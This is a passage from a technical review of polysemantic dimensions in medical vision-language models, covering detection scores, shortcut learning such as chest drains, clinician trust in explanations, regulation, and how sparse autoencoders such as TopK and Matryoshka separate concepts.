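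Their alternative, which needs no judge, takes the images that activate a unit and measures how much the sets of other active units overlap. For two images, the overlap is the number of units active on both divided by the number active on either. If one image activates units A, B and C and another activates A, B and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. A unit for bird wings would score well if beaks and feathers usually appeared in the same images. But a unit that mixed two findings could also score well if those findings usually appeared in the same patients, which makes the score risky in radiology.

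Applying MS to X-rays would require choosing between two imperfect kinds of image encoder. An encoder trained on photographs might rate all chest X-rays as nearly alike, while a medical encoder might fail to distinguish the same findings as the model under study. Renzulli and colleagues include a script for computing MS in the MedSAE code, but their paper reports no results from the script.

### Detection scores

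A detection score measures how well a written description predicts which images activate a unit. Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma both to write the descriptions and to test them. For each unit, they showed it the 15 X-rays with the highest activation and 15 from the middle of the ranking, and asked what the images had in common. They then gave it the resulting description with 30 X-rays that activated the unit and 30 that did not, and asked which ones matched:

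detection score = (activating images accepted + other images rejected) / 60

If MedGemma accepts 24 of the 30 activating images and rejects 20 of the other 30, the score is 44/60, or 0.73. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

Renzulli and colleagues found 21 different descriptions of SAE units that scored at least 70 percent, compared with two for MedCLIP's original dimensions. But the SAE has 8,192 units and MedCLIP has only 512 dimensions. About 30 percent of the units were never active, which leaves roughly 5,700. Renzulli and colleagues do not report how many units or dimensions they scored. If they scored them all, the success rate was 0.37 percent for the active units and 0.39 percent for the dimensions, so the SAE had no advantage by this count.

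Some of the 21 successes could also be due to chance. A judge that flipped a coin for each image would reach 42 out of 60 about once in 750 attempts, or about eight times in 5,700. The highest score, 49 out of 60, is much too high to be chance. There may also have been more than 21 successful units, because Renzulli and colleagues removed duplicate descriptions.

The plot of all the scores is better evidence for the SAE because it compares the proportion of neurons at each level of accuracy rather than their number. High scores were more common among SAE units than among original dimensions. They were also more common than in a control that paired units with one another's descriptions, so the descriptions do contain information about the units. Still, the three distributions had similar shapes.

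The test may have disadvantaged the original dimensions. Renzulli and colleagues counted an image as activating if the value was above 0.0000001. This threshold suits an SAE unit that is zero on most images. But if an original dimension's values are spread evenly around zero, about half of all X-rays count as activating, most with only moderate values. A dimension that rises sharply for pacemakers could then fail the test, because few of its 30 "activating" images would contain one.

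A high detection score also doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic. In principle, a unit that responded to either pacemakers or effusions could get a perfect score with the description "pacemaker or effusion". By a rough count, 11 of the 21 descriptions combine two or more findings or devices. The best-scoring one, at 0.82, is "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema" (air under the skin). Others combine an effusion with edema, or interstitial lung disease with central lines.

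Conversely, a monosemantic unit can get a low score if MedGemma doesn't recognize its concept. Renzulli and colleagues used a small version of MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters stored at reduced precision, and they acknowledge that medical experts still need to check the results. The method's advantage is that a description can mention something no label covers. For example, one of the 21 describes a normal chest X-ray of an upright patient.

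### How many findings share a dimension?

Researchers can also start with concepts and search for the dimensions that respond to each one, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did with PILLAR-0. In their main test, ten dimensions detected a typical finding as well as all 1,152 did, which at first seems to contradict the idea that the model's dimensions are polysemantic. They chose each finding's ten dimensions on a separate set of 600 chest CTs, and weighted each dimension by the difference between its average values in scans with and without the finding. The same detectors also matched the full embedding on 3,630 scans from a different hospital, although the AUROC was lower there (0.686 with ten dimensions and 0.683 with all of them).

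The method also worked on Merlin, where ten of the 512 dimensions gave an average AUROC of 0.839 for 30 abdominal findings. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't give a figure for all 512, so it isn't clear whether ten are enough to match the full set in that model. They did report that unrelated categories of findings, such as those of the liver and the lower chest, shared almost no dimensions.

The paper reports that setting a finding's ten dimensions in PILLAR-0 to zero lowered AUROC about 20 times as much for that finding as for the others. But the average losses it gives, 0.0060 and 0.00003, differ by a factor of 200. With either ratio, the groups of ten dimensions would be selective on average.

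An average over the 17 other findings can hide large effects on closely related ones. The ten dimensions for calcium in the artery walls include nine of the ten for calcium in the coronary arteries, so setting the first group to zero removes nearly all of the second. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report larger losses for this pair, and for emphysema (damaged air sacs) paired with two other lung findings.

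Their published lists make it possible to count how many dimensions serve several findings. The 18 lists have 180 places but contain only 121 different dimensions. Of these, 40 appear in at least two lists and 13 in at least three. If each list were a random choice of ten dimensions, only about 12 would appear more than once, and probably one or none would appear three times. Dimensions 792 and 897 have the most findings, with five each. Some of the shared dimensions are:

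| Dimension | Findings that have it among their ten best |
|---|---|
| 792 | Artery-wall calcium, coronary calcium, enlarged heart, emphysema, thickening around the airways |
| 429 | Medical devices, enlarged heart, emphysema, thickening around the airways |
| 607 | Artery-wall calcium, coronary calcium, enlarged heart, hiatal hernia (part of the stomach in the chest) |
| 457 | Medical devices, hiatal hernia, thickening around the airways |
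| 761 | Enlarged heart, fluid around the heart, fluid around the lungs |

Dimension 761 might represent one broad concept, such as fluid due to heart disease. Dimension 457 is harder to explain as a single concept. But some of the overlap may only reflect findings that occur together, as with dimension 897. Age could explain part of dimension 607's list, since hiatal hernias and calcium in the arteries are both more common in older people.

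The count could also be too low. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ranked dimensions by how reliably they rise when a finding is present and listed only the top ten for each finding, so the lists omit dimensions that reliably fall and those that ranked eleventh or lower. They also covered only 18 findings, so the count leaves out responses to anything else, such as the patient's position or the type of scanner.

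A polysemantic dimension can still belong to a selective group. The ten-dimension lists for medical devices and emphysema share only dimension 429. Suppose each finding raises all ten of its dimensions from 0 to 1, and its score is the sum of those dimensions. A scan that shows only a device scores 10 for devices and 1 for emphysema, and a scan that shows only emphysema scores the reverse. Dimension 429 alone cannot distinguish the two scans because it equals 1 in both, but the scores easily can. Setting the ten device dimensions to zero would eliminate the device score but remove only a tenth of the emphysema score.

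Groups of ten dimensions are therefore useful for detecting a known finding, but they don't help much with interpreting a single dimension. A radiologist who saw only that dimension 429 was high would not know whether to look for a device or for emphysema.

### How few direct measurements there are

The only published measurements of original dimensions in medical vision-language models appear to be the entropy and detection scores for MedCLIP and the lists for PILLAR-0 and Merlin. None controls for findings that occur together.

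There is somewhat more evidence on language models. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) counted how often the neurons most active for one concept were also among the most active for others. On a dataset of parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent in the original model and 18 percent in an SAE with 16,000 units. In PILLAR-0, 40 of the 121 listed dimensions, or 33 percent, serve more than one finding. The 38 and 33 percent figures come from different ways of choosing neurons, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

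Larger medical studies have concentrated on SAE units. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI slices with labels for 121 organs and other body structures. They scored each unit on the ten slices that activated it most, multiplying the average overlap between the sets of organs in those slices by an entropy-based measure that is higher when a few organs account for most of what appears. For each SAE, they averaged the ten highest unit scores.

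Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on an image encoder with random weights, a control that the MedCLIP and PILLAR-0 studies lack. These SAEs scored between 0.038 and 0.202, although the encoder had learned nothing. SAEs trained on BiomedParse, a biomedical model, scored between 0.036 and 0.394, so the worst of them did no better than the control. SAEs trained on DINOv3, a general-purpose model, scored between 0.356 and 0.714. The researchers did not score the original dimensions of either model, so their results don't show how polysemantic those dimensions were or how much the SAEs improved on them.

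## How does it hinder interpretation and clinical trust?

Polysemantic dimensions cause problems when someone uses single dimensions to explain a prediction, correct the model or check it for shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being the disease, such as a chest drain for a pneumothorax. Polysemantic dimensions don't necessarily make a model less accurate, since a group of them can still detect a finding well. Their effect on clinicians' trust is harder to establish because clinicians seldom see a model's dimensions.

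### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

Suppose a model computes a pneumothorax score from two dimensions. A collapsed lung raises dimension A by 1 and dimension B by 0.5. A chest drain also raises A by 1, but it lowers B by 0.5. The score is 0.8A + 0.4B, and the model reports a pneumothorax if the score is above 0.5:

| The scan shows | A | B | Score | Part of the score from A | Score with A set to zero |
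|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Drain, lung fully expanded | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Collapsed lung and drain | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model catches every pneumothorax, but it also raises a false alarm when a doctor has placed a drain only to remove fluid.

Researchers usually name a dimension by looking at the images that activate it most. Suppose again that drains appear in 60 percent of scans with a pneumothorax and 5 percent of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 scans show a pneumothorax, then 60 scans show both findings, 40 show only a pneumothorax and 45 show only a drain. The 60 scans with the highest values of A all show both, so someone who inspects the top 16 could reasonably call A "pneumothorax", "chest drain" or "treated pneumothorax". The 85 scans that show only one finding would distinguish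 between these names, but they rank between 61st and 145th.

The top images can also omit a meaning completely. Suppose another dimension rises by 1 for calcium in the aorta and by 0.8 for a catheter in a newborn's umbilical vein. No patient has both, so if 50 scans show the calcium, the top 50 are all of older adults and none shows the catheter. Renzulli and colleagues reduced this risk by also sampling images from the middle of the ranking, but 15 such images can easily miss a rare meaning.

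Tracing a prediction back to A is just as inconclusive. A contributes 0.8 to the score in each of the first two rows, although the evidence is sound for the first patient and a shortcut for the second. The explanation "dimension A was high" would be accurate for both patients but would not help a doctor tell them apart.

An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses drains as a shortcut has a similar problem. Dimension A is strongly correlated with drains, but so is a dimension that responds only to collapsed lungs, because drains and collapsed lungs often occur together. The auditor can find out by comparing the model's output for scans that show only a drain (0.6) with its output for scans that show neither (0). This test doesn't use the dimensions, and it requires someone to label the drains because CheXpert's "support devices" label is too broad.

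Setting A to zero to remove the shortcut also removes evidence of disease. Every score then falls below 0.5, so the model misses all 100 pneumothoraces. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 detects the pneumothorax in the 40 patients without a drain, but the 60 with a drain now have the same score as a normal scan. With A intact, the direction A + 2B would separate collapsed lungs from drains, since it equals 2 whenever the lung has collapsed and 0 otherwise.

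### What happened when researchers looked for real shortcuts

The closest experimental evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers rather than vision-language models. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in three kinds of network trained on chest X-rays, skin photographs and endoscopy images. Some shortcuts were already in the data, such as pacemakers in CheXpert, which are more common in patients with an enlarged heart. The researchers planted others, such as extra brightness in 10 percent of the X-rays that showed an enlarged heart.

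They compared two ways of finding the images that contain a shortcut. One ranked images by a single dimension, the best one on a separate validation set. The other ranked them by a direction, which a linear classifier had learned from labeled examples. The appendix to the preprint, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), gives the average precision of each ranking, which is 1 if every image with the shortcut ranks above all the others. For pacemakers, the results include:

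| Network and layer | Best single dimension | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 7th convolutional layer | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| VGG16, 10th convolutional layer | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| ResNet50, 3rd block | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50, 4th block | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Vision transformer, last layer | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Over all six shortcuts and nine layers, the direction did better than the single dimension in 50 of 54 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Polysemanticity could explain this, but so could redundancy, where several dimensions represent the same concept. Pahde and colleagues name both as limitations of single dimensions. A direction can combine redundant dimensions, so it would have an advantage even if each one were monosemantic. The fourth block of ResNet50 is an exception because one of its dimensions is close to a pure pacemaker detector, so some layers are much easier to interpret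 than others, even within one network.

Dimension 436 in the VGG16 network shows how the ambiguity of the chest-drain case can arise in practice. It appeared to respond to pacemakers and similar objects, and it contributed strongly to most of the typical patterns behind the network's predictions of an enlarged heart. The network may have been using pacemakers as a shortcut, or the dimension may also have responded to the heart itself. The published analysis doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

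Two other dimensions, 89 and 143, were important when the network relied on the added brightness, but the images chosen to illustrate them did not show this. The reason may be that people don't notice brightness, rather than that the dimensions had several meanings.

The group also tried to remove the planted shortcuts. One method subtracts the shortcut's direction h from the activations x at a chosen layer:

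x′ = x − λ(x)h

where λ(x) sets how much to subtract, for example enough to bring the scan to the average level of scans without the shortcut. A second version subtracts it only from scans that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the shortcut. A third approach trains the network further, with a penalty for relying on that direction. For an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, ResNet50's accuracy was:

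| | Ordinary X-rays | Brightened X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Direction subtracted from every scan | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Direction subtracted from selected scans | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Further training with a penalty | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Subtracting the direction from every scan removed most of the shortcut's effect but made the network worse on ordinary X-rays. In a VGG16 network for skin lesions, the same method cut accuracy on ordinary images from 0.85 to 0.42. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and attribute it to valid concepts entangled with the shortcut. Subtracting the direction only from selected scans avoids the loss for other patients, but in the chest-drain case those scans would belong to patients with drains, whose lungs the model also has to assess. Further training worked better here, probably because it lets the network learn to use other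 evidence.

These experiments removed directions and did not test silencing a single dimension. Silencing one could do little damage in a model as redundant as PILLAR-0, but a shortcut could then also survive in the other dimensions. Report-writing models pose the same risk, and Bouzid and colleagues also saw side effects when they altered SAE units in MAIRA-2.

### Heatmaps show where, not what

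Many explanations of medical images use a heatmap instead of dimensions, coloring each part of the image by its influence on the output. But a heatmap can't separate concepts that occupy the same location. Suppose the edge of a collapsed lung and a drain lie in the same patch of an X-ray, and contribute 0.3 and 0.5 to the pneumothorax score. The heatmap shows 0.8 for that patch, just as it would if the entire contribution came from the lung or from the drain.

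This limitation would remain even if every dimension were monosemantic, because an ordinary heatmap adds up the contributions of all the dimensions. Monosemantic dimensions would allow a separate heatmap for each concept. Pahde and colleagues drew such maps for directions, with mixed results. For a timestamp they had added to endoscopy images, up to 74 percent of the map's total weight fell inside the timestamp. For a black circle around skin lesions, like the view through a microscope, the map and circle overlapped by at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the networks responded only to the circle's border.

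Some shortcuts have no particular location. Extra brightness, for example, affects the whole X-ray, so the researchers didn't try to correct it with a method that requires an outline of the shortcut. Other shortcuts, such as rulers in skin photographs, appear in different places. When the researchers grouped heatmaps by similarity, images with the black circle clustered together, but images with rulers were scattered. The ruler images clustered only when the researchers grouped them by how much each internal dimension had contributed to the prediction. Internal dimensions can therefore reveal shortcuts that heatmaps miss, which is one reason to want dimensions that people can interpret.

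Radiologists also describe images by features other than location. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight* (Li and Li, 2026), a review of liver cancer research, gives the example of "washout", in which a tumor that first takes up contrast dye later looks darker than the surrounding liver. A heatmap that highlights the tumor doesn't show whether the model used washout, the tumor's size or its outline.

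In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic" or in the wrong places. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. The study attributes their distrust to poor heatmaps, but if a model relies on shortcuts, a faithful heatmap would also highlight the wrong places, and the radiologists would be right to distrust the model.

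### Who needs what from an explanation

Trust in AI is a willingness to rely on it despite the risk that it is wrong. *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists, points out that both too much and too little reliance can harm patients. An explanation should therefore raise trust when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. The kind of explanation that can do this depends on the user.

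Developers need to know which cue caused an error so that they can change the data or the model. Polysemantic dimensions make that cue hard to identify, as the chest-drain case shows. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) presents this kind of error analysis as the use for SAEs in medicine. It describes SAEs as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", which can suggest how a model might fail but can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

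Clinicians have to decide whether to accept a model's output for a particular patient. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies in which explanations mattered most when the AI's answer differed from the clinician's. A radiologist who sees a drain and a fully expanded lung would want to know that the model's pneumothorax score came from the drain. Regulators judge a product as a whole, so they mainly need evidence of how well it works, for whom, and under what conditions it fails.

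*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88 percent of whom agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the abnormality together with a written report. However, half the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the formats tested, so an explanation that physicians like may not help them catch errors.

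### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* that heatmaps gave little protection against a biased model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they saw heatmaps as well.

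Models with deliberate biases, such as a tendency to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

Later studies of other kinds of explanation have also found that clinicians follow wrong advice:

- In an online experiment on breast cancer with 28 health professionals, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that high confidence scores increased trust but also over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. Low scores made participants slower and more cautious.
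- Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed heatmaps and diagnoses with percentage confidence to radiographers and students who were reading X-rays of bones. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray was abnormal.

The largest recent experiment tested written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis reached through step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought").

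Radiologists who saw the model's chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their other results make this conclusion less certain. The chain-of-thought answers were also correct more often, with 80 percent of diagnoses right compared with 75 percent for the plain answers. If every radiologist followed the advice, this difference of one case in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage of the chain of thought persisted in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the answers were correct. But it was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this excluded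 the cases where the advice made the most difference.

The chain of thought also did little to stop radiologists from accepting wrong answers. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they adopted the diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with the chain of thought and 30.6 percent with the plain answer. With the list of five, they adopted the wrong first choice 80.0 percent of the time. They followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

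Metzger and colleagues warn that a chain of thought does not reliably reveal what the model used to reach a diagnosis either, and instead gives the most fitting account of that diagnosis. In the chest-drain case, a report-writing model could respond to the drain but write that it saw the edge of a collapsed lung. A clinician could check for that edge, but it would not be the reason for the prediction.

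Explanations built from clinical concepts might do better than heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on concepts or example cases were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Heatmaps and similar methods more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers call this research "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the muscle disease study, with seven radiologists.

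Polysemanticity matters most for explanations of this kind. Suppose a system displays the label "collapsed lung" whenever dimension A is high. For a patient with a drain but no collapsed lung, the label would be wrong but look like a specific medical reason, which might be more persuasive than a vague heatmap. Clinicians were not shown labels taken from polysemantic dimensions in any of the experiments described here, so this danger is plausible but untested. A concept bottleneck model, which must score named concepts before it makes a prediction, is designed to avoid this problem.

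Clinicians' own statements about trust are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a finding by Gaube and colleagues (2021) that clinicians may express skepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. It also describes a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024). In that study, explanations that pointed to features of the image made radiologists more accurate and more receptive to the AI than comparisons with typical cases did. The radiologists were largely unaware that the format affected their reliance. The seven radiologists who distrusted the muscle disease model might therefore have followed its advice anyway.

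Broader reviews of AI in medicine report similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* identified 11 studies, out of 57, in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still reported some over-reliance or related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

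### Is validated performance enough?

Some researchers doubt that clinicians need explanations of individual predictions. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current methods can describe how a system works in general but are unreliable for a single patient. A person who sees a heatmap still has to guess what the model found in the highlighted area, and is likely to assume it was what a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough testing on both the developer's data and data from elsewhere, and cautioned against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

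The experiments since then mostly support their doubts about heatmaps. Explanations may also make unreliable systems look better than they are. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research suggesting that a good explanation can restore some of the trust a system loses through its errors, which helps patients only if the system deserves that trust.

A test can miss a shortcut if the test data contain the same shortcut. Testing at another hospital helps when the shortcut is local. Pahde and colleagues cite networks trained to detect pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital system an X-ray came from, because pneumonia was more common in some systems than in others. Reliance on chest drains is harder to detect this way, since doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothoraces. A model that relies on drains could perform well at every hospital and still miss the untreated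 patients who most need a diagnosis.

Testing can also expose this shortcut, but only if someone thinks to test patients with an untreated pneumothorax separately. The researchers exposed the brightness shortcut by brightening all the test X-rays, which lowered accuracy from 0.81 to 0.44, but they knew to do this because they had planted the shortcut themselves. When a shortcut is unknown, readable dimensions could suggest what to test. Testing and readable dimensions are thus complementary for developers and auditors, whether or not explanations help at the bedside.

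Another reply is that a model that is right 95 percent of the time is still wrong for some patients, and average accuracy doesn't tell a doctor which ones. Li and Li make this point about liver cancer, which varies so much between patients that a model may rely on features relevant only to a subgroup. An explanation could in principle show whether those features apply to a particular patient. This reply is weaker in practice, because clinicians in the experiments often failed to recognize wrong advice even when they were given an explanation.

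### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act treats most AI for diagnostic imaging as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Their instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", include information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

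These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption excludes image analysis. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued guiding principles on transparency that call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that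 manufacturers describe the model, its data, its performance and its limitations.

Neither the AI Act nor these FDA documents require a model's internal dimensions to be readable. A manufacturer could meet their transparency provisions with clear instructions and good evidence of performance, even if every dimension in the model were polysemantic.

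## How does a sparse autoencoder split an embedding into concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can make an embedding easier to interpret by rewriting it as a sum of a few directions that each stand for one concept. It learns these directions from the embeddings alone, without a list of diseases or devices. Researchers then have to work out what each direction means, and they can give a well-separated direction the wrong name.

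### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an embedding x into a longer code z, and a decoder, which converts the code back into an approximate embedding x′. Renzulli and colleagues used the standard version for MedCLIP:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x′ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. Each number in z is one unit. A row of E holds the weights that determine how active a unit is, and the ReLU switches the unit off if the result is negative. The matching column of D is the unit's decoder vector, the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

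‖x − x′‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of all the units' activity, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the embedding by using one unit for each dimension's positive values and another for its negative values. Its units would then be as polysemantic as the dimensions.

When several codes give the same reconstruction, the penalty also favors the one with the least total activity. In the earlier example, three concepts share two dimensions, with an effusion at (1, 0), a pacemaker at (−0.5, 0.87) and a turned patient at (−0.5, −0.87). These directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both produce the embedding (1, 0). The activity adds up to 1 in the first code and 4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which contains only the effusion. This is the right choice as long as most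 scans show only a few of the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not depend on the embedding's axes. If we rotated every embedding and rotated the SAE's weights to match, its codes and loss would stay the same. An SAE can therefore separate concepts that share dimensions, whether they do so because of superposition or an arbitrary rotation.

An average X-ray activated about 0.2 percent of the 8,192 units in the MedCLIP SAE, or roughly 16. Metzger and colleagues point out that a model with many layers needs a separate SAE for each layer of interest.

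### The three concepts, run by hand

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions perfectly. The rows of E and the columns of D are then those directions, and the constants are zero. The code is the three scores worked out earlier, (1, 0, 0) for an effusion alone and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for an effusion with a pacemaker.

From these codes, the decoder rebuilds the first embedding exactly but not the second:

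| The scan shows | Embedding | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Effusion and pacemaker | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The second reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. The pacemaker and effusion directions point partly away from each other, so each concept lowers the other's unit by 0.5. In the last row, the reconstruction is perfect although the code misses all three concepts.

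The error in the second row comes from the encoder, because the decoder would have reconstructed the embedding exactly from the code (1, 1, 0). Other encoder weights could fix this pair of concepts but not every pair. The effusion unit would have to equal 1 whether the effusion appears alone, with a pacemaker or in a turned patient, so neither of the other two directions could affect its value. In two dimensions, this is only possible if the unit's weights are all zero, and it would then have the same value for every scan.

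The L1 penalty causes a separate error, usually called shrinkage. If a scan shows only an effusion and its unit has activity a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activity is 0.9 instead of 1, even though nothing interferes with the effusion. Halving every activity and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors at 1, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) explains.

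A larger SAE could also remove the error for pairs, but in an unhelpful way. It would have an extra unit for each of the three pairs, double all the encoder weights and subtract 1 before the ReLU. The effusion unit would then equal 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 for an effusion alone but 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 for an effusion with a pacemaker. The unit for that pair would equal 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. Every scan with one or two of the concepts would activate exactly one unit, with no reconstruction error and a smaller penalty than for two active units. However, no single unit would be active for every scan with an effusion.

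The training objective can therefore favor one unit for "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" over a separate unit for each finding, especially if the two often occur together. This might explain some of the combined names that MedGemma gave to MedCLIP's units, but nobody has tested this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

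### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

A newer type of SAE, the TopK SAE, keeps the k most active units for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and researchers can choose the number of active units directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. In tests on language models, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed hidden states better than a ReLU SAE with the same number of active units. However, TopK does not remove interference between concepts. With k = 2, the effusion with a pacemaker still has the code (0.5, 0.5, 0).

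TopK also gives every input the same number of units, which is a poor fit for radiology. A normal chest X-ray may need very few, while one from intensive care may show several findings, tubes and wires. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues, instead sets an average of k units per input by keeping the nk largest activities across a batch of n inputs.

Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two X-rays, one normal and one from intensive care. The three most active units have values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 for the normal X-ray, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the intensive care X-ray. TopK keeps the two largest values from each X-ray, including the 0.1. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 0.9 from the normal X-ray and all three from the intensive care X-ray.

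Under the rule BatchTopK uses in training, a patient's code would depend on which other patients were in the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives this dependence as the reason BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold after training. The threshold is the average of the smallest activity kept in each of many batches. When Bussmann and colleagues applied BatchTopK to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, some inputs activated one unit and others more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed the inputs better than TopK did, but they did not test whether people found its units easier to interpret.

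Large dictionaries tend to replace a broad concept with many narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs address this problem by nesting several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In Wesp and colleagues' largest version for CT and MRI, the dictionaries consisted of the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 units. Each had to reconstruct the embedding on its own, and training minimized the average of the four errors. The first 128 units therefore had to capture whatever was most useful across many images, leaving finer details to later units.

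The units became more specialized at deeper levels. For BiomedParse, the median unit was active on about 40,000 images at the first level and 1,200 at the last. Wesp and colleagues also report that 3,682 units were coherent, meaning that the images that activated them most strongly had more organs in common than expected by chance. The last level held 2,610 of these, or 71 percent, but it also adds 75 percent of all units, so coherent units were not especially common there.

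Renzulli and colleagues suggest trying BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on MedCLIP. The existing medical SAEs differ in too many ways to show which variant is best:

| Model | Dimensions | Units | Sparsity method | Active units per image | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 512 | 8,192 | L1 penalty | about 16 | 0.98 |
| Merlin | 512 | 1,024 | L1 penalty | not reported | not reported |
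| BiomedParse | 1,536 | 8,192 | BatchTopK, Matryoshka | 160 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| DINOv3 | 1,024 | 8,192 | BatchTopK, Matryoshka | 40 | 0.65 to 0.84 |

For the last two models, the figures for units and activity describe the version that Wesp and colleagues preferred, and the explained variance covers all 32 versions they trained for each model.

### Explained variance and dead units

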